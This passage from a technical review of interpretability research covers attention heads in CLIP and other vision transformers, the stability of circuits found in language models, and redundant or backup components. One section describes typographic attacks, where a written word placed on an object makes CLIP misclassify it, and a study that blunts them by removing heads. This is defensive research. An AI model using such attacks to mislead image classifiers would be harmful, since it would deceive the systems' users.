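However, the heads can't specialise in single classes. With three heads for each of 1,000 classes, the network's 144 heads must belong to about 21 modules each on average. If most modules are in the last few layers, as the tabby module is, the heads there must belong to many more. These numbers and the side effects on similar classes are consistent with each head carrying evidence for a family of classes.

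Su and colleagues report no comparison with three random heads, or with heads from the same layers that had middling similarity. They also did not check whether another 200 photographs would yield the same three heads. They describe their method of finding heads as "neither causal nor involving edge discovery", and accept that a module may include heads that don't matter or leave out heads that do.

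### Heads that respond to written text

The strongest recent case for the view concerns a different behaviour. If someone sticks a note reading "banana" onto an object, CLIP may classify the object as a banana, which researchers call a typographic attack. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) searched five OpenCLIP models (openly released versions of CLIP) for the attention heads responsible and removed those heads.

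They first looked for the layers where information about the text appears. They added a false class name to each photograph and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually with depth. Accuracy for the word was low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and ended above 99% in all five models.

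To find the heads that carry the word, they printed text across the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a typographic attention score:

T(head) = Σ over photographs of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

Here "attention" means the class token's attention to the other tokens through that head. In ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe's sharp rise began just after them.

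A high score doesn't prove that a head responds to text. The text was always at the bottom of the picture, so a head that always attends to the bottom would also score well, and the formula doesn't compare the results with those for the same photographs without text. The next step partly guards against this by using photographs with a false word at a random position. Hufe and colleagues went through the heads from the highest score down, setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head out only if removing it improved the model's accuracy on the photographs with false words. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by a full percentage point or ten removals in a row had brought no improvement.

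Their final sets contained 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with and without a false word added to the picture. It also includes a simpler defence that Hufe and colleagues tried at a reviewer's suggestion, in which software finds and blurs text before the model receives the picture.

| Model | Heads removed | False word: intact | False word: heads removed | False word: text blurred | No added word: intact | No added word: heads removed |
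|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Removing the heads recovers 92% of what blurring recovers in ViT-B, but only 67% in ViT-G. Only attention can move information from the patches to the class token, so most of the text's remaining influence must pass through heads that the search didn't select. Blurring is the better defence, but comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much of the effect the selected heads account for.

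The finding also held for pictures unlike those used in the search. Hufe and colleagues had chosen the heads using computer-printed words in three fonts. Removing the same heads raised accuracy by about 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with handwritten sticky notes. Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on two smaller sticky-note collections, although these have only 180 and 110 pictures. On ordinary photographs of food and aircraft, losses were mostly under one point, and the largest was 1.74 points, for ViT-L on aircraft.

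If the heads carry text, removing them should also make the model worse at reading. Removing them lowered accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the number of candidate words. This supports the interpretation, because if removing the heads had improved scores on the attacked photographs only by chance, we would not particularly expect it to damage reading.

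Hufe and colleagues then tested whether a partial change gives a partial effect. In each selected head, they fixed the class token's attention to itself at α and rescaled its attention to the patches to sum to 1 − α. They varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the attack weakened as α rose. The result at α = 1 adds little to the earlier one, because the head then takes nothing from the patches, which is close to removing it. But the intermediate values show that the attack depends on how much the heads take from the image.

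They also examined head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which had the highest score in that model. It attended more to the patches when a photograph had an added word, and the amount of attention separated these photographs from the originals with an ROC-AUC of 0.887 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On photographs without an added word, its attention split into two clusters, and in the high cluster they found watermarks and copyright tags that were already in the photographs. This response to incidental text fits the view that components have stable jobs.

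Hufe and colleagues report no comparison with random heads, and the Waterbirds results show that random removal can sometimes help a good deal. They also searched for heads separately in each model, including a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, where removing the heads they found raised accuracy on attacked melanoma photographs from 62.1% to 81.4%. The procedure therefore works in several models, which is a weaker finding than the same heads working in all of them.

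### Removing an unwanted cue

Two other projects use specialised components to correct models that rely on the wrong evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines classes such as "freight car", whose ImageNet photographs often show graffiti. The components it uses are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. One entry might correspond to graffiti and another to wheels.

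The researchers took seven classes with known problems of this kind. For each, they traced the features behind the prediction on a single photograph, identified the one for the unwanted cue by inspection, and removed it. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848, but the network became better at telling real members of the class from pictures that contain only the cue. The average AUC for this distinction rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses the whole training set for each class reached 0.917.

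This result is striking because a component found on one photograph per class had the expected effect on many others, which suggests the effect was not a one-off. Success was more likely because the researchers already knew which cue to look for and used a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to produce components with a single meaning. Circuits they built from the network's own neurons reproduced its behaviour much less well than circuits built from autoencoder features, with a faithfulness of 61% against 94% in the standard ViT. One could accept that stable, specialised components exist and still doubt that neurons or heads are the right place to look for them.

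Maliha and Hougen, in *CIGMA*, do work with heads, in three large models that take both pictures and text. For each picture they find the part that the prediction depends on most, treat it as the foreground, and cover everything else with the picture's average colour. The change in the model's predicted probabilities, B, measures its reliance on the background. They then switch off each head in turn and compute

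score(head) = average over pictures of (B with all heads working − B with this head off)

A high score means that the model depends less on the background when that head is removed. Removing the 16 heads with the highest scores raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 68.9% to 86.2% on Waterbirds, and from 62.4% to 84.7% on a test of hair colour in photographs of celebrities.

Maliha and Hougen also checked whether other pictures would give the same ranking of heads, which few such studies do. They did three runs, each with a different random 40% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly. The rank correlation between runs was 0.92 to 0.94, and fewer than one head in ten moved by more than five places. The pictures all came from the same datasets, and two random 40% samples share many pictures, so this is evidence of stability under modest changes.

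A head could get a high score even if it had little to do with backgrounds. If switching it off made the model give nearly the same answer to every picture, covering the background would no longer change the answer. The large gains in accuracy suggest that this isn't the main explanation for the high scores. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of background reliance. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found that many CLIP errors attributed to backgrounds under a common benchmark come from unusual viewpoints, changes of scale or confusion between similar objects.

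### Sets of heads and single heads

Most of this evidence about transformers concerns sets of components rather than single ones. Su and colleagues changed three heads at once, Maliha and Hougen changed 16, and Hufe and colleagues changed between 8 and 29. The class circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found also consist of many connections. If removing eight heads stops an attack, the heads may have contributed equally to the word's influence, or one may have contributed nearly all of it.

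When Maliha and Hougen removed only the early, middle or late members of their 16 heads, accuracy fell slightly, by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. Yet *CIGMA* reports that removing all 16 raises accuracy by 7.6 to 24.8 points. Either the groups interact very strongly, or the two sets of measurements aren't comparable. If the groups do interact this strongly, the role of any one head depends on which others are working. Nam and colleagues (2025) reached that conclusion about Llama 3 language models in *Causal Head Gating*, and also found several different small sets of heads that were each enough for the same task.

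Such interactions can also cause a search to miss heads that matter. Hufe and colleagues left a head out only if removing it helped immediately. If two heads both carry the written word and either is enough for the attack to work (an OR arrangement), the search puts each one back in turn and misses both, even though removing them together would have stopped the attack. This may partly explain why removing the chosen heads in ViT-G recovers only two thirds of what blurring does.

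These studies make it quite believable that a late head like Joseph's carries evidence for cats, probably along with evidence for other animals. They give much less reason to expect that changing this head alone would flip the answer on most pictures of cats. The clearest effects of removing a single native component are still in convolutional networks, as with the bed unit. The nearest equivalent for a head is head 5 in layer 6, but the removal experiments took out the whole set of heads, so the evidence for its individual role is where it attends.

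## The view that localisation results are products of sample and method

Maliha and Hougen were unusual in repeating their search for heads on other samples of pictures. On a more sceptical view, a localisation result means little until someone has repeated the search in this way, because different examples or settings might have picked out different components. Almost all the evidence for this view comes from language models, where researchers can generate thousands of nearly identical test sentences, so applying that evidence to images takes some judgement.

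### From one exact effect to a circuit

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as an estimate, much as a poll is an estimate of how people will vote. The effect of patching component A is exact for any one pair of inputs but varies between pairs, so the quantity of interest is its average over all the pairs to which the behaviour applies:

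μ(A) = average of effect(A; x, x′) over all such pairs (x, x′)

Researchers estimate μ(A) from the n pairs they have:

m(A) = (1/n) · Σ effect(A; xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

They then use a rule to turn the estimates into a circuit, for example by keeping the components with the largest values:

circuit = select(m(A), m(B), m(C), …; settings)

The settings include the cutoff, the way of averaging, and the value that replaces an ablated activation.

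Selecting connections by a cutoff can turn small changes in their estimated effects into visible changes in the circuit. Suppose there is room for only one of two connections, with true average effects of 0.52 and 0.48, and each one's effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of half its average. With 100 pairs, the weaker connection will have the higher estimate in about 13% of samples. If the standard deviation is as large as the average, this rises to about 29%. When many connections lie close to the cutoff, some will enter or leave the circuit in almost every new sample, even though the network is the same and no estimate has moved far.

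Exact effects are also slow to compute. GPT-2 small, a text model with as many layers and heads as ViT-B, has 32,491 connections between components, and measuring each one exactly takes separate runs on every example. Most searches therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in an activation between the two inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs.

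### How much the circuits changed

Méloux and colleagues first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half its average. When they approximated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise to the existing variation.

They then tested whole circuits on three language tasks. In indirect object identification, the model must complete "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". In subject-verb agreement, it must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a number above 41. Besides GPT-2 small, they used Llama 3.2 1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and a version of it trained to follow instructions.

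For each task and model, they used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets, drawing examples from the original one with replacement. They repeated the search on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They also tried newly generated examples and reworded prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between circuits.

| Task | Model | Resampled examples | New examples | Reworded prompts |
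|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
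| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |

The average similarity for resampled examples is 0.56, which is what two circuits of equal size would have if they shared about 72% of their connections. The perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence, because GPT-2's circuit for verb agreement consisted of a single connection. Without that row, the average falls to 0.50.

Resampling the original examples changed the circuits more than generating new examples did, which is odd. The error rates suggest that the two sets of runs differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of examples. For Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect object task, the circuit's answer differed from the full network's on 66% of inputs after resampling, but on only 15% with new examples. We shouldn't expect a search that can't find a working circuit to find the same one twice, so some of the lowest overlap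 figures may reflect poor circuits more than unstable ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's circuits for the same task differed from the full network on only 11% of inputs after resampling, and their overlap was still just 0.67.

Changing the settings often had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-trained Llama model, using the same Greater-Than data. Six of them found circuits with nearly the same error rate, 19% or 20%. One of the six was the group's median circuit, and the other five overlapped with it by only 0.09 to 0.57. A researcher who ran just one version would not have known that another circuit was about as accurate with almost entirely different connections.

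The choice of connections wasn't arbitrary, however. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once for GPT-2 on Greater-Than, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections, and the most common connection appeared in 92% of them. They acknowledge that their overlap measure could hide a stable core among connections that vary between circuits, because it weights every connection equally.

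Image researchers who study heads and not connections can avoid one of these problems, because a ViT-B has only 144 heads and they can patch each one exactly instead of using EAP. Effects still vary between pictures, however. Suppose ten heads each move the cat-minus-dog difference by 1.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between photographs. The head with the largest effect on any one photograph will move the difference by about 1.8 there, but on the next photograph we should expect it to have an effect of only 1.0, and one of the other nine will probably have the largest effect. Picking the strongest head on a single picture therefore exaggerates that head's importance, even when every measurement is exact.

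The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted text by adding random noise to the word vectors, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small varied with the strength of the noise. An image researcher faces a similar choice between blurring a cat, painting it out, and using a picture of a dog instead.

### How much of the variation is avoidable

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, divide the problem into three kinds of variance and argue that they call for different responses. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when new examples come from the same source. They reduce it with a different score, called CEAP. Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input from its corrupted to its clean version in small steps, but they combine the measurements differently:

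EAP-IG score = (total change in the activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ over steps of (gradient at that step × change in the activation during that step)

A simplified version of Wu and colleagues' own counterexample shows why this matters. It has two connections and three steps.

| Connection | Change at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
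| P | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 | 2 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 |

Most of the change in P happens while the output isn't responding to it. EAP-IG still credits P for this change and ranks it above Q, which has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks connections correctly when their effects are additive, and that EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

They tested this on four language models by drawing four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, though they were not consistently more faithful. The greater overlap shows that some of the instability comes from imprecise scores, which better methods can fix. But CEAP can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact effects.

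Sample-wise variance is a different matter. A circuit can be faithful on average and still get terrible scores on individual examples. Wu and colleagues measure

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(full network)|

where Q is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and clean inputs. On one sentence the score reached 20, although most sentences from the same template had low scores. They found that the extreme values usually came from examples on which Q(full network) was close to zero, so a small gap between the circuit and the network became enormous after the division.

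A high unfaithfulness score on one photograph is poor evidence that the circuit fails there unless the raw gap between the circuit and the full network is also large, because the score divides that gap by the change in the full network's output. Suppose a photograph shows a cat half hidden behind a sofa, so that painting it out changes little. The clean input raises the full network's output measure by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, so the gap is 0.10 and the unfaithfulness is 10. On another photograph the figures are 0.80 and 0.60, so the gap is twice as large, but the unfaithfulness is only 0.25. The faithfulness formula that Mueller and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it also divides by the size of the network's behaviour. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all examples before dividing, which prevents a few examples with small changes from dominating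 the result.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data and better scores would help only if there were one correct circuit to find. In an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation can pass the usual tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, explanations are non-identifiable when incompatible ones pass all the same tests.

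They trained a very small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to check every possible circuit. XOR also has more than one natural algorithm, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". These always give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

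Méloux and colleagues ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A place counted as a match only if changing it had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 locations altogether.

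The count of 85 is inflated, because a working circuit can still work with a useless connection added, and the search counted both versions. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope that networks that have to do many things with limited capacity will have fewer competing interpretations.

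One of their tests did use images. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which received just three numbers from the earlier part. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers, and the complete network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. This shows that the problem isn't limited to logic puzzles, but the network is much smaller than a vision transformer with 1,000 classes, whose circuits nobody can enumerate.

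More data would reduce sampling noise, but even unlimited data would not remove non-identifiability. In the resampling study, Méloux and colleagues say that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it.

Whether it matters that another sample or method could pick out different components depends on the claim. Someone who wants to stop CLIP from reading sticky notes only needs a set of heads whose removal works, even if removing another set would work as well. But calling a head the place where the network decides between cats and dogs implies that other accounts of the decision are wrong. Passing the usual tests isn't enough to support that claim if a rival account would pass them too.

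### Whether different circuits work differently

Two circuits that share few connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must answer "D". They searched for circuits separately with words of different frequencies, from rare to very common, and repeated each search three times. Across five Pythia models, this produced 75 circuits.

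Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, even though the circuits for rare and common words looked specialised when judged by their connections. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. They also trained small models that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the negative result isn't simply a failure of the tests.

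In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method much more widely, running circuit searches on GPT-2 small for the indirect object task with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits was 0.04. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The choice of evaluation measure affected the conclusion most, while the choice of prompts made almost no difference. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of randomly chosen pairs differed in their main layers.

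Mahale also checked whether these circuits were interchangeable and concluded that they weren't, because they tended to get a similar share of prompts right but not the same prompts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. This figure needs careful interpretation because the smallest circuits were right about half the time, and two coin tosses wouldn't agree beyond chance either. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts, so they differed mainly in which few prompts they got wrong.

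The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose settings that gave reasonably faithful circuits, while Mahale included many circuits that barely worked. Together, the studies suggest that when two circuits both work well, low overlap between them is weak evidence of different mechanisms. They also suggest that whether a circuit works well depends heavily on the settings.

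Results also depend on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, in five language models. When the components were whole heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%. Heads therefore look much more stable than neurons, which supports claims about individual heads, but the stable components weren't specific to their task. With the same search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that one method found for different tasks.

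For images, this means that finding a head in the circuit for every tabby photograph wouldn't show that the head is specific to tabbies, because it might appear just as reliably in the circuits for bananas. Checking for the head in the circuits for unrelated classes would settle this and take little work.

Results derived from a circuit can be more stable than the circuit itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to construct steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. In two searches on different samples, the circuits' connections overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the resulting vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. An image researcher might likewise be able to reliably identify the direction in the activations that represents "tabby", but not the connections that produce it.

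### Wording in text, pose and background in photographs

Wu and colleagues consider rephrasing variance, the remaining kind, the hardest to remove. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that followed several templates, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [noun] that the [nouns] [verb]". In GPT-2 small, the circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups, with many shared connections within each group and almost none between them. The model seems to solve what we would call one task in at least two ways.

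The separation was milder on two programming tasks. Circuits from different templates had average overlaps of 0.21 to 0.45, depending on the model, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of the same size. Wu and colleagues also tried models that OpenAI researchers had trained to use few connections, hoping that this would force a single circuit for all templates, but it did not.

In one example, the circuit for a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch television shows and" was tested on "The teachers the parent". The full network gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With only the borrowed circuit working normally, the wrong forms got 0.22 more than the correct ones. In the other direction, the second sentence's circuit worked fairly well on the first, giving the correct forms a lead of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full network. This one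 pair of sentences shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier table, where circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 after prompts were reworded. Averaging may explain the difference. The invented example below uses photographs and varies the viewpoint instead of the wording.

| Connection | Effect, cat facing the camera | Effect, cat from the side | Average, half of each | Average, 90% facing |
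|---|---|---|---|---|
| From ears and muzzle | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| From body outline | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| From fur pattern | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If half the photographs show the cat's face and half show it from the side, a search that keeps the two strongest connections will select ears and outline every time. The circuit looks very stable, but the model never uses both connections on the same photograph. If 90% of the photographs show the face, the search will select ears and fur instead, and the resulting "tabby circuit" will do badly on cats seen from the side. Resampling from the same collection would never reveal this, because every sample would have roughly the same mixture of views.

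Other work on language models suggests that wording often has a moderate effect. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, reports that rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did, although renaming the fields in the prompt changed it more. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), two prompt styles shared 73% of the heads identified for a task. But a shared head may not do the same thing in both prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that has the same general role in two templates but carries quite different signals in them. It also reports that different heads can carry similar signals.

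Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. This goes further than their evidence, because in their clearest case the templates fell into two groups, and a short list of circuits might cover most of the ways a model solves a task. Photographs could be harder to group, because the angle of a cat, the background and the lighting all vary gradually. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the circuits for most Greater-Than templates formed a continuum with no clear groups.

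Vision transformers may not handle pose as GPT-2 handles grammar. Anani and colleagues have begun to test how image circuits change with the choice of photographs, but the experiments on wording all used text. If pose or composition does determine which circuit a model uses, the picture of a tabby and a collie together may be a special case. The cat-dog head could then work on most pictures of that kind and still contribute little to recognising a cat on its own.

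## The view that behaviour is carried by overlapping, redundant components

Two searches on different photographs may return different circuits because the search is unreliable, or because the network contains several sets of parts that can each produce the behaviour and each search found one of them. The second explanation reflects the third view of localisation results, on which patching a component can have a real, repeatable effect even if that component is not the circuit. Other heads might carry the same evidence for the cat as Joseph's head, or Joseph's head might have its effect only because many other heads are also working.

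### Two toy networks

In the earlier toy networks, heads A and B each output 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 when someone has painted the cat out. If the answer depends on the larger output (OR), patching A in has an effect but removing it has none. If the answer depends on the smaller output (AND), removing A has an effect but patching it in has none.

An experimenter who can only remove heads can still tell these networks apart by removing both heads together.

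| Logit difference | Change without A | Change without B | Change without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × max(A, B) − 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 × min(A, B) − 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| 2A + 2B − 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The interaction is the change from removing both heads minus the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. It is negative when each head compensates for the loss of the other, and positive when each is useless without the other. Adding up the effects of single removals would give 0 points in the first network and 8 in the second, although the behaviour accounts for 4 points in both.

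Real components are rarely exact duplicates. If A outputs 1 and B only 0.7 in the network that uses the larger value, removing A lowers the score by 1.2 points and removing B doesn't change it. B appears to do nothing, and A appears less than a third as important as it is. Yet B alone could restore 2.8 of the 4 points on the painted-out picture. The figure of 0.7 is realistic, because Heimersheim and Nanda cite it as the share of a lost effect that backups recovered in one language model. They add that the original component can usually still be detected in such cases, since 30% of a large effect is fairly large.

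Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because it relies on a counterfactual test from the philosopher David Lewis. Under this test, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Removing one component applies the test, but if two components are duplicates, removing either one leaves the effect in place. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so a null result from a single removal doesn't show that the component played no part. Mueller also discusses preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and another, such as a backup head, would have produced it had the first been absent.

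Testing every combination of heads would solve the problem, but a ViT-B has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the work by removing the known main components first and then measuring how much more each remaining component matters:

growth(B) = damage from removing B with A already gone − damage from removing B alone

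In the toy network that uses the larger value, this growth is 4 − 0 = 4. Gong and colleagues tried the method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had documented backup heads. Ranking heads by growth identified the backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network. Image researchers could similarly remove Joseph's attention head and look for heads that then matter more to the tabby score.

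### Backups and counterweights

Researchers had usually expected that ablating an important component would badly damage performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) cite this expectation from Morcos and colleagues (2018), whose claims about class-selective channels Zhou, Sun and colleagues had disputed. McGrath and colleagues then described a 7-billion-parameter language model that often didn't behave this way. They gave it prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as which sport a person played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

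They compared what a layer added directly to the answer's logit with how far the logit fell when they removed the layer. Removing a layer also deprives later layers of an input, so the logit should fall by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. On average, later layers made up for only part of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which encourages redundant components and would otherwise have been an obvious explanation.

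Some compensation comes from the way attention weights are normalised. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking one position shifts its weight to the others. For example, a head might give scores of 3 to each of two patches showing a cat's ears and 0 to a patch of carpet. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If each ear patch supplies one unit of cat evidence and the carpet none, the head delivers 0.98 units. Blocking one ear raises the other's weight to 0.95, so the head still delivers 0.95 units. An experimenter who blocked one patch at a time would conclude that neither ear mattered much. This could easily happen in vision transformers, because neighbouring patches of an animal often look alike.

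Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something else fails. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a strength λ, where +1 is the normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the opposite statement. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal is weak enough, and more after that. Instead, the later components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

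contribution of r = own(r) + γ(r) · λ

Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence against an abrupt switch, though a gentle curve might fit as well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. It opposes the main neurons' signal in the intact model, and opposes it less when an experimenter weakens the signal. The researchers selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other components.

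A network with no redundancy can still appear to repair itself when a component is removed, if another component had been counteracting it. Suppose head A adds 4 points to the score for "cat" and a second head subtracts 1 point whenever A is active. Removing A also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3 points. The second head seems to have repaired a quarter of the damage, but the network has no other way to recognise the cat. To show redundancy, an experimenter would have to find a second component that can support the right answer by itself.

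### Removing groups of blocks from an image model

All these experiments on backups used language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) is the closest recent test on images. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which pass information along the sequence of patches through a running memory. The smallest model has six blocks of each kind after its convolutional layers. Kousar and Zia replaced the blocks' outputs with their averages, first one block at a time and then all six blocks of a kind together, and measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

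| Blocks removed | Sum of six single losses | Loss with all six removed | Ratio | Ratio for shuffled changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.1 points | 3.9 points | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Attention | 3.0 points | 20.6 points | 7.0 | 2.5 |

A ratio above 1 can occur even if blocks don't compensate for each other. Accuracy changes only when a label flips, and two unrelated changes may flip a label together when each is too small to do so alone. To account for this, Kousar and Zia made changes of the same size at the same places, but shuffled the channels so that the changes were unrelated to what the blocks had computed. They used the same shuffle for all blocks within a stage of the network, which preserved any tendency of the blocks' changes to reinforce each other. The shuffled changes also compounded, but much less (last column). Most of the compounding therefore depended on what the blocks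 compute, as the redundancy view predicts. The two larger models gave similar results.

The evidence for pairs of blocks is weaker. Of the 66 possible pairs, nine had a statistically reliable interaction, all negative, and none of these paired a Mamba block with an attention block. But when Kousar and Zia repeated the shuffling test on the four strongest pairs, only one clearly exceeded its control, with an interaction of −2.16 points compared with −1.32 for the control. This looks more like slight overlap among many blocks than a main block with a dedicated backup.

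These experiments removed whole blocks, so they don't show whether single heads have backups. Ordinary vision transformers may also have less redundancy. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer with 12 attention layers, removing one layer lowered performance by 2.1 points on average, compared with 0.34 points per block in the smallest MambaVision.

### Class circuits and how much they overlap

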